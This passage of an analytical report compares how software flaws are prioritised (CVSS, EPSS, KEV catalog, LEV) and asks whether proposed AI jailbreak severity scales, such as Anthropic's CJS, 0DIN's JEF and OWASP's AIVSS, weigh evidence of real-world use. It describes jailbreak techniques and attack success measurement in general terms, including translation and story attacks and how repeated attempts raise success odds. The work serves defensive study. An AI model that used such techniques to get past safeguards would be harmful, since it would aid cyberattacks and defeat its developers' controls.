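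Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports a similar comparison for the next version. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or above achieved 74.6% coverage with 50.7% effort and about 6% efficiency. EPSS achieved similar coverage with about 6% effort and 47% efficiency. With roughly 239,000 scored flaws, the CVSS rule means fixing about 121,000 and the EPSS rule about 14,000. Under either rule, around 7,000 of the fixed flaws are ones that attackers go on to use. Compared with fixing the same number of flaws at random, the CVSS rule had about one and a half times the coverage, and EPSS about twelve times.

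EPSS version 5 came out on June 15, 2026, and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 for ranking, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. The company credits improvements in modeling, calibration and the system for recognizing published exploit code. Version 3 scored 0.779 in the 2022 test, apparently on the same kind of measure, but the tests used different months, flaws and sensor data, so the lower scores since then don't show that the model has got worse.

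All of these results come from people who build EPSS. Empirical Security trains and runs the model and sells support for it. The tests also favor EPSS because its builders trained it to predict what certain sensors would record and then graded every rule on those sensors' records, which neither CVSS nor the KEV catalog aims to predict. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests, because FIRST publishes the methods and results but not the underlying data or the model (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*).

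### An independent test

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, avoided this problem by counting a flaw as exploited if it appeared in a public record, the KEV catalog. They studied CVEs published from mid-March to the end of 2025 and, separately, those published in the first three months of 2026. For each flaw, they reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, leaving out flaws already in the catalog. They then selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many CISA added to the catalog in the following 180 days.

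| | March to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws CISA listed later | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| CVSS result with other choices among tied flaws | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Caught by neither | 21 | 6 |

In 2025, EPSS clearly outperformed CVSS, correctly predicting eight times as many flaws as random selection would have. In early 2026, it correctly predicted one fewer than CVSS. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither the EPSS list nor the CVSS list.

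The CVSS results depend heavily on how ties are broken. Base scores move in steps of 0.1, so tens of thousands of flaws share at most 101 possible values. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and the remaining 1,678 places on the CVSS list had to be filled from 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the earliest published. Even the luckiest possible choice would have brought the CVSS total to only nine, well short of 16, so the EPSS lead in 2025 does not depend on the tie-breaking rule. In early 2026, however, CVSS led only because of that rule, since a random choice among the tied flaws would have caught 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS. A company that decides to fix the 9.8s first but cannot fix them all has the same problem, and in practice follows whatever order its software happens to use. EPSS rarely has this problem because its probabilities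 are much finer.

One flaw in the study shows how the scores can change. A week after the flaw was published in December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 3.5%, and it was on both lists. By day 30, the NVD had assigned its own CVSS score of 8.8, which took the flaw off the CVSS list, and the flaw's EPSS score had risen to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to the catalog in March 2026.

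A KEV listing is an imperfect label for exploitation. The catalog gives the date of listing, not of the first attack, and a flaw outside it may still be under attack. The study's 180-day window is also much longer than the 30 days EPSS forecasts. Most importantly, KEV listings are far rarer than sensor detections. Only about 0.1% of the 2025 group entered the catalog during the window, so just 0.83% of the flaws EPSS selected counted as successes, compared with 47% in the builders' test. The builders measured whether sensors would detect an attempt, while Martinuz and Ceravolo measured whether CISA would confirm one and list it. A team deciding what to patch probably cares about an outcome between these two.

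The 30-day wait also removes many of the most urgent cases. Of the 132 flaws in the 2025 group that reached the catalog within 210 days of publication, 70 were listed by day 7 and 92 by day 30, so the main comparison covers only the 40 listed after that, which may be the hardest to foresee. When Martinuz and Ceravolo made the selection on day 7, EPSS caught 23 of 60 and CVSS caught 14, although CVSS could have caught 21 with a lucky choice among ties. The early 2026 group had only 11 later listings, so a difference of one flaw means very little. The study used version 4 of EPSS throughout, so it doesn't test the improvement in version 5.

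Combining the signals might do better. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, selected flaws that were in the KEV catalog or had an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then kept those with a CVSS score of 7 or above. Among 28,377 flaws, this rule caught 85.6% of those that security vendors had reported as exploited and was 18 times as efficient as using CVSS alone. But Martinuz and Ceravolo note that the study took all its EPSS and KEV data from a single date. That date may have come after some of the attacks, when the signals already reflected them, so the rule would probably catch fewer flaws in daily use.

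### Attacks that come before the warning

EPSS scores only published CVEs, so it can't forecast attacks that begin before publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025. For about 29% of them, exploitation began on or before the day the CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.4% of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). The publication date is an imperfect measure of when defenders could have known about a flaw, and Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (2026), for *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that the reality is more complex. Log4Shell, for instance, was public a day before its CVE record appeared.

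For these flaws, roughly a quarter of the total, neither EPSS nor a public catalog could have warned the first victims, though both can still help later targets. For many other flaws, evidence of exploitation doesn't appear for months. The median time from publication to VulnCheck's evidence of exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026.

CISA's catalog can list a flaw even later. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, counted 1,726 entries in the catalog on September 26, 2026. A quarter were added within eight days of the flaw's publication, but the median was 246 days. The median overstates CISA's delay because the agency also adds old flaws.

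The gaps in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws are easier to demonstrate. In February 2026, it had 1,513 entries, while VulnCheck's had 4,599. VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real machines with real flaws. In the first half of 2026, the decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that the free government list falls short, but attacks on its own machines are fairly direct evidence. Some of the difference is deliberate, since Mell and Spring describe CISA's catalog as limited to flaws relevant to government systems and critical infrastructure. A third of VulnCheck's new entries affected website management software, many of them WordPress plugins.

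Garrity also checked whether attackers were more likely to exploit flaws found with the help of AI. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. So far, then, AI's role in finding a flaw is not a reason to give it higher priority.

### Estimating past exploitation

On the day of GCVE's count, about a quarter of the entries in CISA's KEV catalog had an EPSS score below 0.1. A low score may be correct, since attackers may have moved on, but Mell and Spring argue that EPSS systematically underrates flaws with a history of exploitation. EPSS's builders chose not to feed the sensors' past detections back into the model, so an attack this month doesn't directly raise next month's score. Version 3 did, however, take KEV status into account.

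Mell, then at NIST, and Spring, at CISA, proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) to fill this gap. It estimates the probability that a flaw has already been exploited, using only its past EPSS scores. As Greenbone, a security company, explains, the calculation multiplies together the chances that nothing happened in each period and subtracts the result from 1. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the EPSS scores at the start of n successive 30-day windows, then in simplified form:

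LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a flaw has had an EPSS score of 2% in each of twelve windows, or about a year. The chance of no exploitation in any of them is 0.98¹², or about 0.785, so LEV is about 21.5%, more than ten times the current EPSS score. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* describes a second version that divides each day's score by 30 and multiplies over days instead of windows. It takes more computing but picks up changes within a window. For a steady 2% over 360 days, it gives almost the same answer, 21.3%.

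Mell and Spring suggest ranking flaws by the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV probability, and 1 if the flaw is in a KEV catalog. The flaw in the example would move from 2% to 21.5%, or to 100% if CISA listed it. Adding up LEV over all the flaws a catalog is meant to cover also estimates how many entries it should have. For a hundred flaws like the one in the example, the estimate would be about 21 or 22 exploited flaws, but it wouldn't show which flaws those were.

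Mell and Spring describe LEV as a lower bound, because they expect EPSS scores to be too low for flaws that attackers have already used. But LEV also assumes that a flaw's chance of being exploited in one window doesn't depend on whether it was exploited in earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 flaws each score 2% every month, and attackers exploit 20 of them each month. If attackers pick the 20 at random, about 215 different flaws will have been exploited after a year, as LEV predicts. If they always pick the same 20, the total will still be 20. Attackers do seem to return to the same flaws. Jacobs and colleagues found activity against almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022 alone, compared with 12,243 over six and a half years. EPSS allows for some of this by giving regularly attacked flaws higher scores, but LEV could still be too high for old flaws with low scores. Mell and Spring acknowledge that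 LEV's margin of error is unknown, because the exploitation data needed to test it is not public.

### Attention to exploit code

EPSS has long recorded whether exploit code exists. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, asked whether knowing how many people are interested in that code also helps. Their GitHub Popularity Metric counts the distinct users who have created, starred (bookmarked) or forked (copied) any GitHub project about a given CVE.

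The researchers compared the metric with a combined list of 4,610 known exploited flaws, most of them from VulnCheck's catalog. The list included about 1.4% of all the CVEs they collected, 17.5% of the 7,978 that had their own GitHub project, and 43% of the 2,012 whose projects had attracted at least 12 users. Public code is therefore a useful signal, and it is considerably stronger when the code is popular.

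The cutoff of 12 gave the best balance of efficiency and coverage, with an F1 score of about 0.51. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high. This calculation covers only flaws that have a GitHub project. The metric caught 62% of the known exploited flaws in that group but only 19% of all 4,610 known exploited flaws, because most of them had no such project. Only about 2.5% of all CVEs have one, so the metric is better suited to supplementing other signals than to replacing them.

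Akhoundali and colleagues also tested whether people were just reacting to CISA's announcements. For 412 flaws, they compared the busiest 30-day period before the KEV listing with the busiest one after it. The average was 176 interactions before and 14 after. They conclude that the metric is predictive. It does rise before CISA lists a flaw, but it may not rise before attacks begin, because CISA lists a flaw only after an attack. In one of their examples, from September 2021, the earliest GitHub projects contained exploits that attackers were already using. The researchers also included only flaws that had drawn some attention in the 30 days before listing, which biases the comparison toward early interest.

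The metric can reveal flaws that other systems ignore. One CVE had the status "rejected", which normally means it was issued in error, but its exploit projects had drawn 166 users. A few days after the researchers noticed it, somebody leaked internal chats in which the Black Basta ransomware group mentioned the flaw. Its status changed to "published" in March 2025. In another 1,603 cases, exploit code had appeared on GitHub at least a day before the CVE record.

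The existence of exploit code may become a weaker signal as AI makes code easier to produce. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Shaikh (2026) points out in *FORGE* that EPSS counts published code without checking that it works. Shaikh's AI agents triggered 68% of 603 flaws in a laboratory for about $1.50 each, and they succeeded about as often on flaws with low EPSS scores as on those with high ones. The agents attacked small applications built to make the flaws reachable, so the rate would probably be lower on real systems. Still, if most flaws are this cheap to exploit, attackers must be choosing among them for other reasons, such as how many worthwhile targets run the software. Attackers also don't need public code, since about a third of the flaws that ransomware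 groups used in 2025 had no public or commercial exploit by January 2026.

Popularity is harder to produce than code, but attackers can fake it, for example by buying stars for unimportant flaws to waste defenders' time. Counting each user once limits what a single account can do, but GitHub has since stopped showing who starred a project. Version 5 of EPSS uses a modified metric that adds up stars, forks and watches without checking how many different people they come from. This metric is one of many inputs, so fake stars would probably shift a flaw's score less than the metric itself.

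## Do jailbreak severity ratings take exploitation into account?

Software teams had severity scores for about fifteen years before they had the KEV catalog or EPSS. AI developers are also starting with severity scores. Several organizations have proposed ways to rate jailbreak severity, and one proposal came directly out of a June 2026 dispute over whether a particular jailbreak mattered.

### The Fable 5 episode

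Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. That Friday, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

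Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Officials had described a jailbreak to Anthropic only verbally, and Anthropic inferred that they were relying on the report from Amazon's researchers. Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that a spokesman said only that governments often seek Amazon's advice on security risks and that the company keeps those discussions private.

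Anthropic argued in its defense that weaker models could do the same. It tested eight of them on the exploit demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product back on the market. Its account also changed slightly. On June 12 it described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it did not add until June 30 that the model had written exploit code in one case. But an outside expert, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

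On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier aimed at the reported technique. CyberScoop describes this as an agreement with the Commerce Department reached after weeks of negotiation.

The dispute was about what the jailbreak made possible, and evidence of exploitation played no visible part in it. Anthropic said that nobody had sent it a concerning narrow jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and the letter cited none. Anthropic complained that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry. It announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute.

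### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic published the draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), after Fable 5's return. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the reviewer judges | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would be severe |
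| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

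Capability gain depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. Suppose a jailbroken model lists a hundred suspected flaws in a program, but only three are real. An attacker would still need an expert to identify those three, so the jailbreak scores lower than one that produces only the real flaws.

Anthropic separates skill in hacking, which falls under capability gain, from skill in handling language models, which falls under ease of weaponization. A technique that takes a specialist days of prompting but yields an exploit few human experts could write scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A prompt that anyone can paste in but that produces only a beginner's lesson gets the opposite scores. Ease of weaponization is rated as if the attacker already has the technique, because discoverability covers how hard it is to get.

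If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 ("None" or "Informational"). Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. The other levels are CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding scores makes sense on a scale like this because expected loss is likelihood times damage, and adding logarithms multiplies the numbers behind them. The first two axes roughly represent damage and the last two likelihood, so a CJS level is closer to a crude estimate of risk than a CVSS base score is. But the likelihood half is a judgment about how easy an attack would be. Such judgments have been a poor guide to which software flaws attackers choose, as Shaikh's experiment with AI agents suggested.

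The initial level is a floor. Reviewers may raise it if they think the total understates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has already produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, because it relies on a fundamental ability of the model.
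- The jailbreak can be combined with other unfixed ones, and the combination is materially worse.

The floor prevents a developer from accepting the four scores and then lowering the resulting rating because it seems too alarming. But a developer can still give low scores in the first place, most obviously for capability gain, where a zero ends the process. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, the company would probably have rated the Amazon jailbreak CJS-0, which is merely informational, even though the government had treated the finding as a national security matter.

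Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. A published severity scale would at least give researchers and developers something specific to disagree about, such as which existing tools can do the same job.

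### A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three versions of an imaginary jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could have found the flaw. In these, the jailbreak is rated more severe because it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The third is set in the present, when Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three versions, and the third is rated lower only because attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

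CVSS has no equivalent. Log4Shell's base score is still 10.0, no matter how many other ways into a company's network attackers have gained since 2021. A jailbreak's CJS level can go out of date within months, because each newly released model may raise the baseline. The floor doesn't prevent reviewers from updating the level later, provided that it limits them only within a single assessment, since a later assessment starts from new scores.

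Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's severity rating can fall while exploitation rises. When Log4Shell actually became public in December 2021, finding it stopped being a rare ability, and attacks on it rose sharply the same day. A jailbreak whose only use was to find the flaw would have dropped to CJS-0 just as the flaw became most dangerous. That drop is reasonable, since attackers no longer needed the jailbreak, but it means that a low CJS level is weak evidence of how much harm people are doing with the kind of help the jailbreak provides.

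The scoring could also become circular. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and jailbreaking either one unlocks the same dangerous ability. If each company counted the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both could score capability gain as zero, and neither would have much reason to fix its jailbreak quickly. Anthropic avoided this problem in June by reporting that other models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass. A final version of the scale would need to count another model as an existing tool only if it has the ability without a bypass.

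### When attackers start using a jailbreak

The CJS scale counts public availability directly, through its discoverability score. In the earlier example, the trusted researcher's secret universal jailbreak scores high for breadth but zero for discoverability, while the narrow one circulating on a public forum scores low for breadth but gets the full score for discoverability. If the researcher's notes leaked, the universal jailbreak's total would go up.

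If investigators then linked the narrow jailbreak to ten break-ins, none of its four scores would have to change, because the technique was already public and is no broader or easier to use than before. CVSS and the KEV catalog, by contrast, do take such evidence about software flaws into account.

| What people know about the technique | CVSS exploit maturity | KEV catalog | CJS discoverability |
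|---|---|---|---|
| Only a trusted reporter has it | Unreported | Not listed | Zero |
| It is public, with no known attacks | Proof-of-Concept | Not listed | Full score |
| It is public, and attackers are using it | Attacked | Can be listed | Full score |
| It is hard to find and not public, but attackers are using it | Attacked | Can be listed | Low |

The last row is the most worrying. A skilled group that develops its own jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and the harder the technique was to find, the lower its discoverability score. If the developer discovers such a group in its records, it has found people who are able and willing to do harm, but their jailbreak will score lower on discoverability than a trick that hobbyists share. A high capability gain could still raise the overall level, but the group's activity adds nothing to the total.

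Anthropic's three reasons for raising the level are only examples, so reviewers could also raise it for active use. But none of the three is an observed attack, so whether active use counts would depend on the reviewer. Under CVSS, a reported attack is enough for the value Attacked, which keeps a flaw at its base score while flaws with other values drop. CJS would have to do the opposite and raise the level of jailbreaks with evidence of use, because unused ones keep their initial level.

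Observed use could also help reviewers score capability gain correctly. A developer may conclude from its own tests that a jailbreak offers nothing new. If criminals still jailbreak that model when a weaker one would do the job without a bypass, they probably see some advantage in it, perhaps speed or reliability. They could be mistaken or just following a fashion, but repeated use by competent attackers would be a good reason to run the tests again. Wrongly scoring the gain as zero is a particularly serious error because a zero ends the scoring.

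Anthropic's plans for responding to jailbreaks do mention active use. In the June 30 post, the company promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that, among other characteristics, someone is actively using to devastate critical power grids or banking systems. That bar is much higher than CISA's, which a failed attack on a decoy machine can meet. Anthropic also said it would staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and use the severity scale to calibrate its response. It did not say how a smaller amount of malicious use would affect the priority of a medium-severity jailbreak, the case where a security team would most want a rule.

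### The Frontier Model Forum's rating

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the largest AI developers, proposed its own rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades a jailbreak by its capability gains, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three CJS axes. Discoverability has no obvious counterpart, although a technique that anyone can look up is in a sense easier to deploy. None of the three criteria measures whether a jailbreak is in active use.

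In June, the Forum's executive director listed its six member firms for a congressional subcommittee as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). They include all four companies that Anthropic had named, counting itself, as drafting the earlier scale, along with two of their main competitors. This makes the Forum's version more likely to become a common standard, though membership does not commit a firm to using the rating. It also means that the companies whose models would be rated are sponsoring the rating.

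The members could still learn about exploitation from one another. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. A company that learned from another member that attackers were using a technique could give its own fix higher priority, whatever the technique's rating. Outsiders could not check such a decision.

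### How 0DIN and OWASP score

0DIN, a bug bounty program that pays researchers for jailbreaks of AI models, needs a rating to sort submissions. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) score runs from 0 to 10 and is based on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the outputs are.

The last part is fairly mechanical. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven automated tests on subjects such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. Each test scores an answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains, and these scores feed into the overall score, which 0DIN uses for triage and disclosure. On the anthrax test, for example, 0DIN accepts a submission only if the answer scores at least 70%. Two people who run the same answer through the same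 test should get the same result, which is an advantage over asking reviewers how much a jailbreak helps an expert.

JEF treats prohibited content as the harm, while CJS looks at capability gain. A model that recites prohibited material available in any library could score high on a test for prohibited content but would show no capability gain. JEF also includes the number of vendors affected in its measure of breadth, which CJS does not. A technique that works on five companies' models gives attackers more choice and needs five companies to fix it, so it may well be more likely to be used. But that is again a reason to expect attacks, and none of 0DIN's three criteria covers whether any have happened. Two techniques with the same reach and outputs get the same score even if one is popular with criminals and the other has never been used outside research.

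The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of common software risks, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS covers much more than jailbreaks, including corrupted training data and AI agents that pursue the wrong goals. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* argues that CVSS does not adequately capture attacks that manipulate a model through crafted inputs, and proposes scoring rubrics that also consider the environment a system runs in.

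Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026, with a focus on AI agents. Chris Hughes, who wrote the article and is a founding member of the AIVSS project, mentions two features related to exploitation. The first is a set of exploitability factors. Exploitability normally means how easily someone could carry out an attack, so a high value is not evidence that anyone has. The second is the decision-tree method of SSVC, which the project has integrated. An organization that kept SSVC's question about exploitation when scoring an AI system could use it to record observed attacks, though it would still need a way to find out about them. Neither the four CJS axes nor 0DIN's three criteria provide a place to record such attacks.

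### Scoring jailbreaks with the software tools

One apparently simpler option is to give jailbreaks ordinary CVSS scores that include exploit maturity. Bahar and Wazan (2024) tried something close to this in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*. They collected 56 attacks on language models, most of them from research papers, and had three language models score them with CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's general risk rating and DREAD, an older Microsoft method that considers factors such as damage and ease of attack. The researchers averaged the models' answers, then measured the spread of the scores relative to the average.

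The scores varied very little from one attack to the next, especially under systems like CVSS that offer only a few fixed values for each question. A rating that gives nearly every jailbreak the same score doesn't help decide which to fix first. The scores are probably so similar because many CVSS questions have the same answer for every jailbreak of a hosted model. For instance, the attacker always comes in over the network and doesn't need to trick another user into clicking anything.

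The result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because language models asked to rate things may tend toward the same safe middle values, and averaging three raters smooths out some of the remaining differences. Human experts might have given more varied scores. Also, the attacks that researchers describe in papers are mostly public proofs of concept with no known criminal use, so SSVC's question about exploitation would have had much the same answer for most of them. The study therefore supports the case for a scale designed for jailbreaks, but it can't show whether exploitation evidence would help to distinguish between them, because exploitation hardly varied among the attacks.

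### Would the ratings repeat the mistake of CVSS?

Hughes welcomes the CJS axes as "a solid foundation" but worries about how people will use them. He points to a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If developers can never eliminate jailbreaks, they have to rank them, as software teams rank vulnerabilities. Those teams spent two decades learning that a severity score is useful only alongside evidence of exploitation and knowledge of the systems at risk. Hughes fears that AI developers will go through the same stages, using simple severity scores to tick boxes while the real risks lie elsewhere.

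He overstates some of his evidence. He cites research that choosing flaws by CVSS severity is no better than choosing at random, but it did somewhat better than random in Empirical Security's comparison. He also describes CISA's 2026 directive as the end of federal deadlines based on CVSS, although CISA had set deadlines from its KEV catalog since 2021. His main point still holds, because EPSS did far better than CVSS by using information that the CVSS base score leaves out.

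Hughes also wants a rating to reflect where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a minor nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a serious threat in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The developer often can't see where a customer is running the model, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. CVSS has long allowed such adjustments, but most organizations have skipped them, and Hughes expects the same with jailbreak ratings.

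Anthropic could answer that severity and exploitation are separate questions and that a rating for new findings has to start with severity. When a researcher reports a jailbreak, there is usually no evidence either way about whether anyone has used it. Waiting for that evidence would mean waiting until people had been harmed, and Anthropic says it wants its own staff and safety partners to find the major jailbreaks first. CISA similarly requires agencies to patch the worst flaws on public servers within three days, even without a KEV listing. A universal jailbreak that greatly speeds up expert hackers seems to deserve similar treatment.

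Anthropic could add that the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. Both can test what a technique makes a model do, as the weaker-model comparison showed. Evidence of use would come largely from the developer's private records, so a level that depended on it would be hard for anyone else to verify. SSVC also keeps exploitation separate from its other answers. On this view, the severity level can leave out exploitation as long as someone considers it afterwards.

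This answer works well for CJS-4, where the decision would be the same with or without an attack, but it is much less convincing for CJS-1 and CJS-2. In CISA's table, a KEV listing makes the most difference for the flaws that look least alarming, and the same would probably be true of jailbreaks. A developer with twenty medium jailbreaks and time to fix five would do well to start with any that criminals are using. The published drafts don't include this advice, and a developer who sorts the twenty by level alone could put one already in use last.

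## What is the jailbreak equivalent of public exploit code?

When exploit code for a software flaw is public, anyone can download it, run it against a vulnerable machine and expect much the same result each time. The closest equivalent for a jailbreak is the full text of a prompt, or a script that sends several prompts in order. But a prompt that worked once may fail later because the developer has changed a classifier, or just because the model's answers vary. So a public prompt is weaker evidence of danger than public exploit code, unless someone has measured how well the prompt works.

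### A maturity scale for jailbreaks

The scale below applies the idea of CVSS exploit maturity to jailbreaks. It is an original illustration, not a standard that any developer uses.

| Stage | Evidence that would place a technique there | Nearest CVSS value |
|---|---|---|
| Privately reported | The developer or a trusted tester has reproduced the technique from a confidential report | Unreported |
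| Publicly described | A public account explains the method well enough for a skilled reader to rebuild it, but gives no ready-made prompt | Unreported |
| Working prompt public | Anyone can copy the full prompt or script, and an independent tester has made it work on a named model version | Proof-of-Concept |
| Packaged | A tool or paid service applies the technique for users who don't need to understand it | Attacked |
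| Seen in malicious use | A developer or investigator has linked the technique to someone trying to do harm | Attacked |

"Packaged" corresponds to Attacked because CVSS gives the same value to a toolkit that simplifies attacks as to a reported attack. "Publicly described" has no separate value in CVSS, but it should have one here because a language model takes instructions in ordinary words. Someone who understands why a jailbreak works can often write a new version without programming.

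Some techniques are easy to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had privileged access to GPT-5.6 before release and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Those jailbreaks were privately reported. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe dozens of jailbreak methods in general terms and give the details only to vetted readers, so any method known only from their paper would count as publicly described.

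The bug bounty program 0DIN has packaged several jailbreak techniques that it had already disclosed to the affected companies. According to Thal, they are now ready-made tests for garak and PyRIT, free tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft for checking the safety of language models. A user can run one with a single command. Metasploit similarly packages software exploits, and a Metasploit module was a fairly good predictor of attacks in the EPSS tests. A packaged jailbreak may be a worse predictor, because 0DIN publishes only after developers have had a chance to respond.

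Techniques can skip stages. For example, if a criminal group invents a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the jailbreak goes straight to malicious use. A technique's label should therefore be the most advanced stage with good evidence, even if earlier stages are missing. The discoverability axis of Anthropic's CJS scale covers roughly the first three stages.

### What counts as working

The result of a software exploit is usually easy to check, such as whether the attacker's code ran. A jailbreak produces text, and somebody has to judge whether that text is harmful, relevant and useful. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a jailbreak got a harmful answer, and this rate depends heavily on who or what judges the answers.

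Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They used 50 harmful requests and judged success in three ways. The first and simplest method counted any answer that contained no standard refusal phrase. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third asked another language model whether the answer was specific and convincing. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the first method, 62.7% by the second and 2.7% by the third. When the researchers read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

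No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack based on a fictional story scored zero when judged by the classifier and 37.3% when judged by the language model. The number and arrangement of attempts also affected scores. In the original tests on one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, and the story attack scored 32%. When the researchers collected five answers for the story attack instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%.

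Extra attempts help because language models choose their words partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A technique with a 5% success rate has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). A tester who tries it only once will therefore probably report that it doesn't work, even though an attacker who can make 20 attempts will probably succeed.

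LEV uses the same formula for software flaws and depends on the same doubtful assumption of independence. The 5% could be an average in which one request in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do. An attacker who repeats a single request 20 times would then still have only a 5% chance of success. But repetition did matter when Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older model from Meta, each of the 50 requests with no jailbreak. With one try per request, none succeeded by any of the three methods. With 100 tries per request, half succeeded according to the strictest judge, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%.

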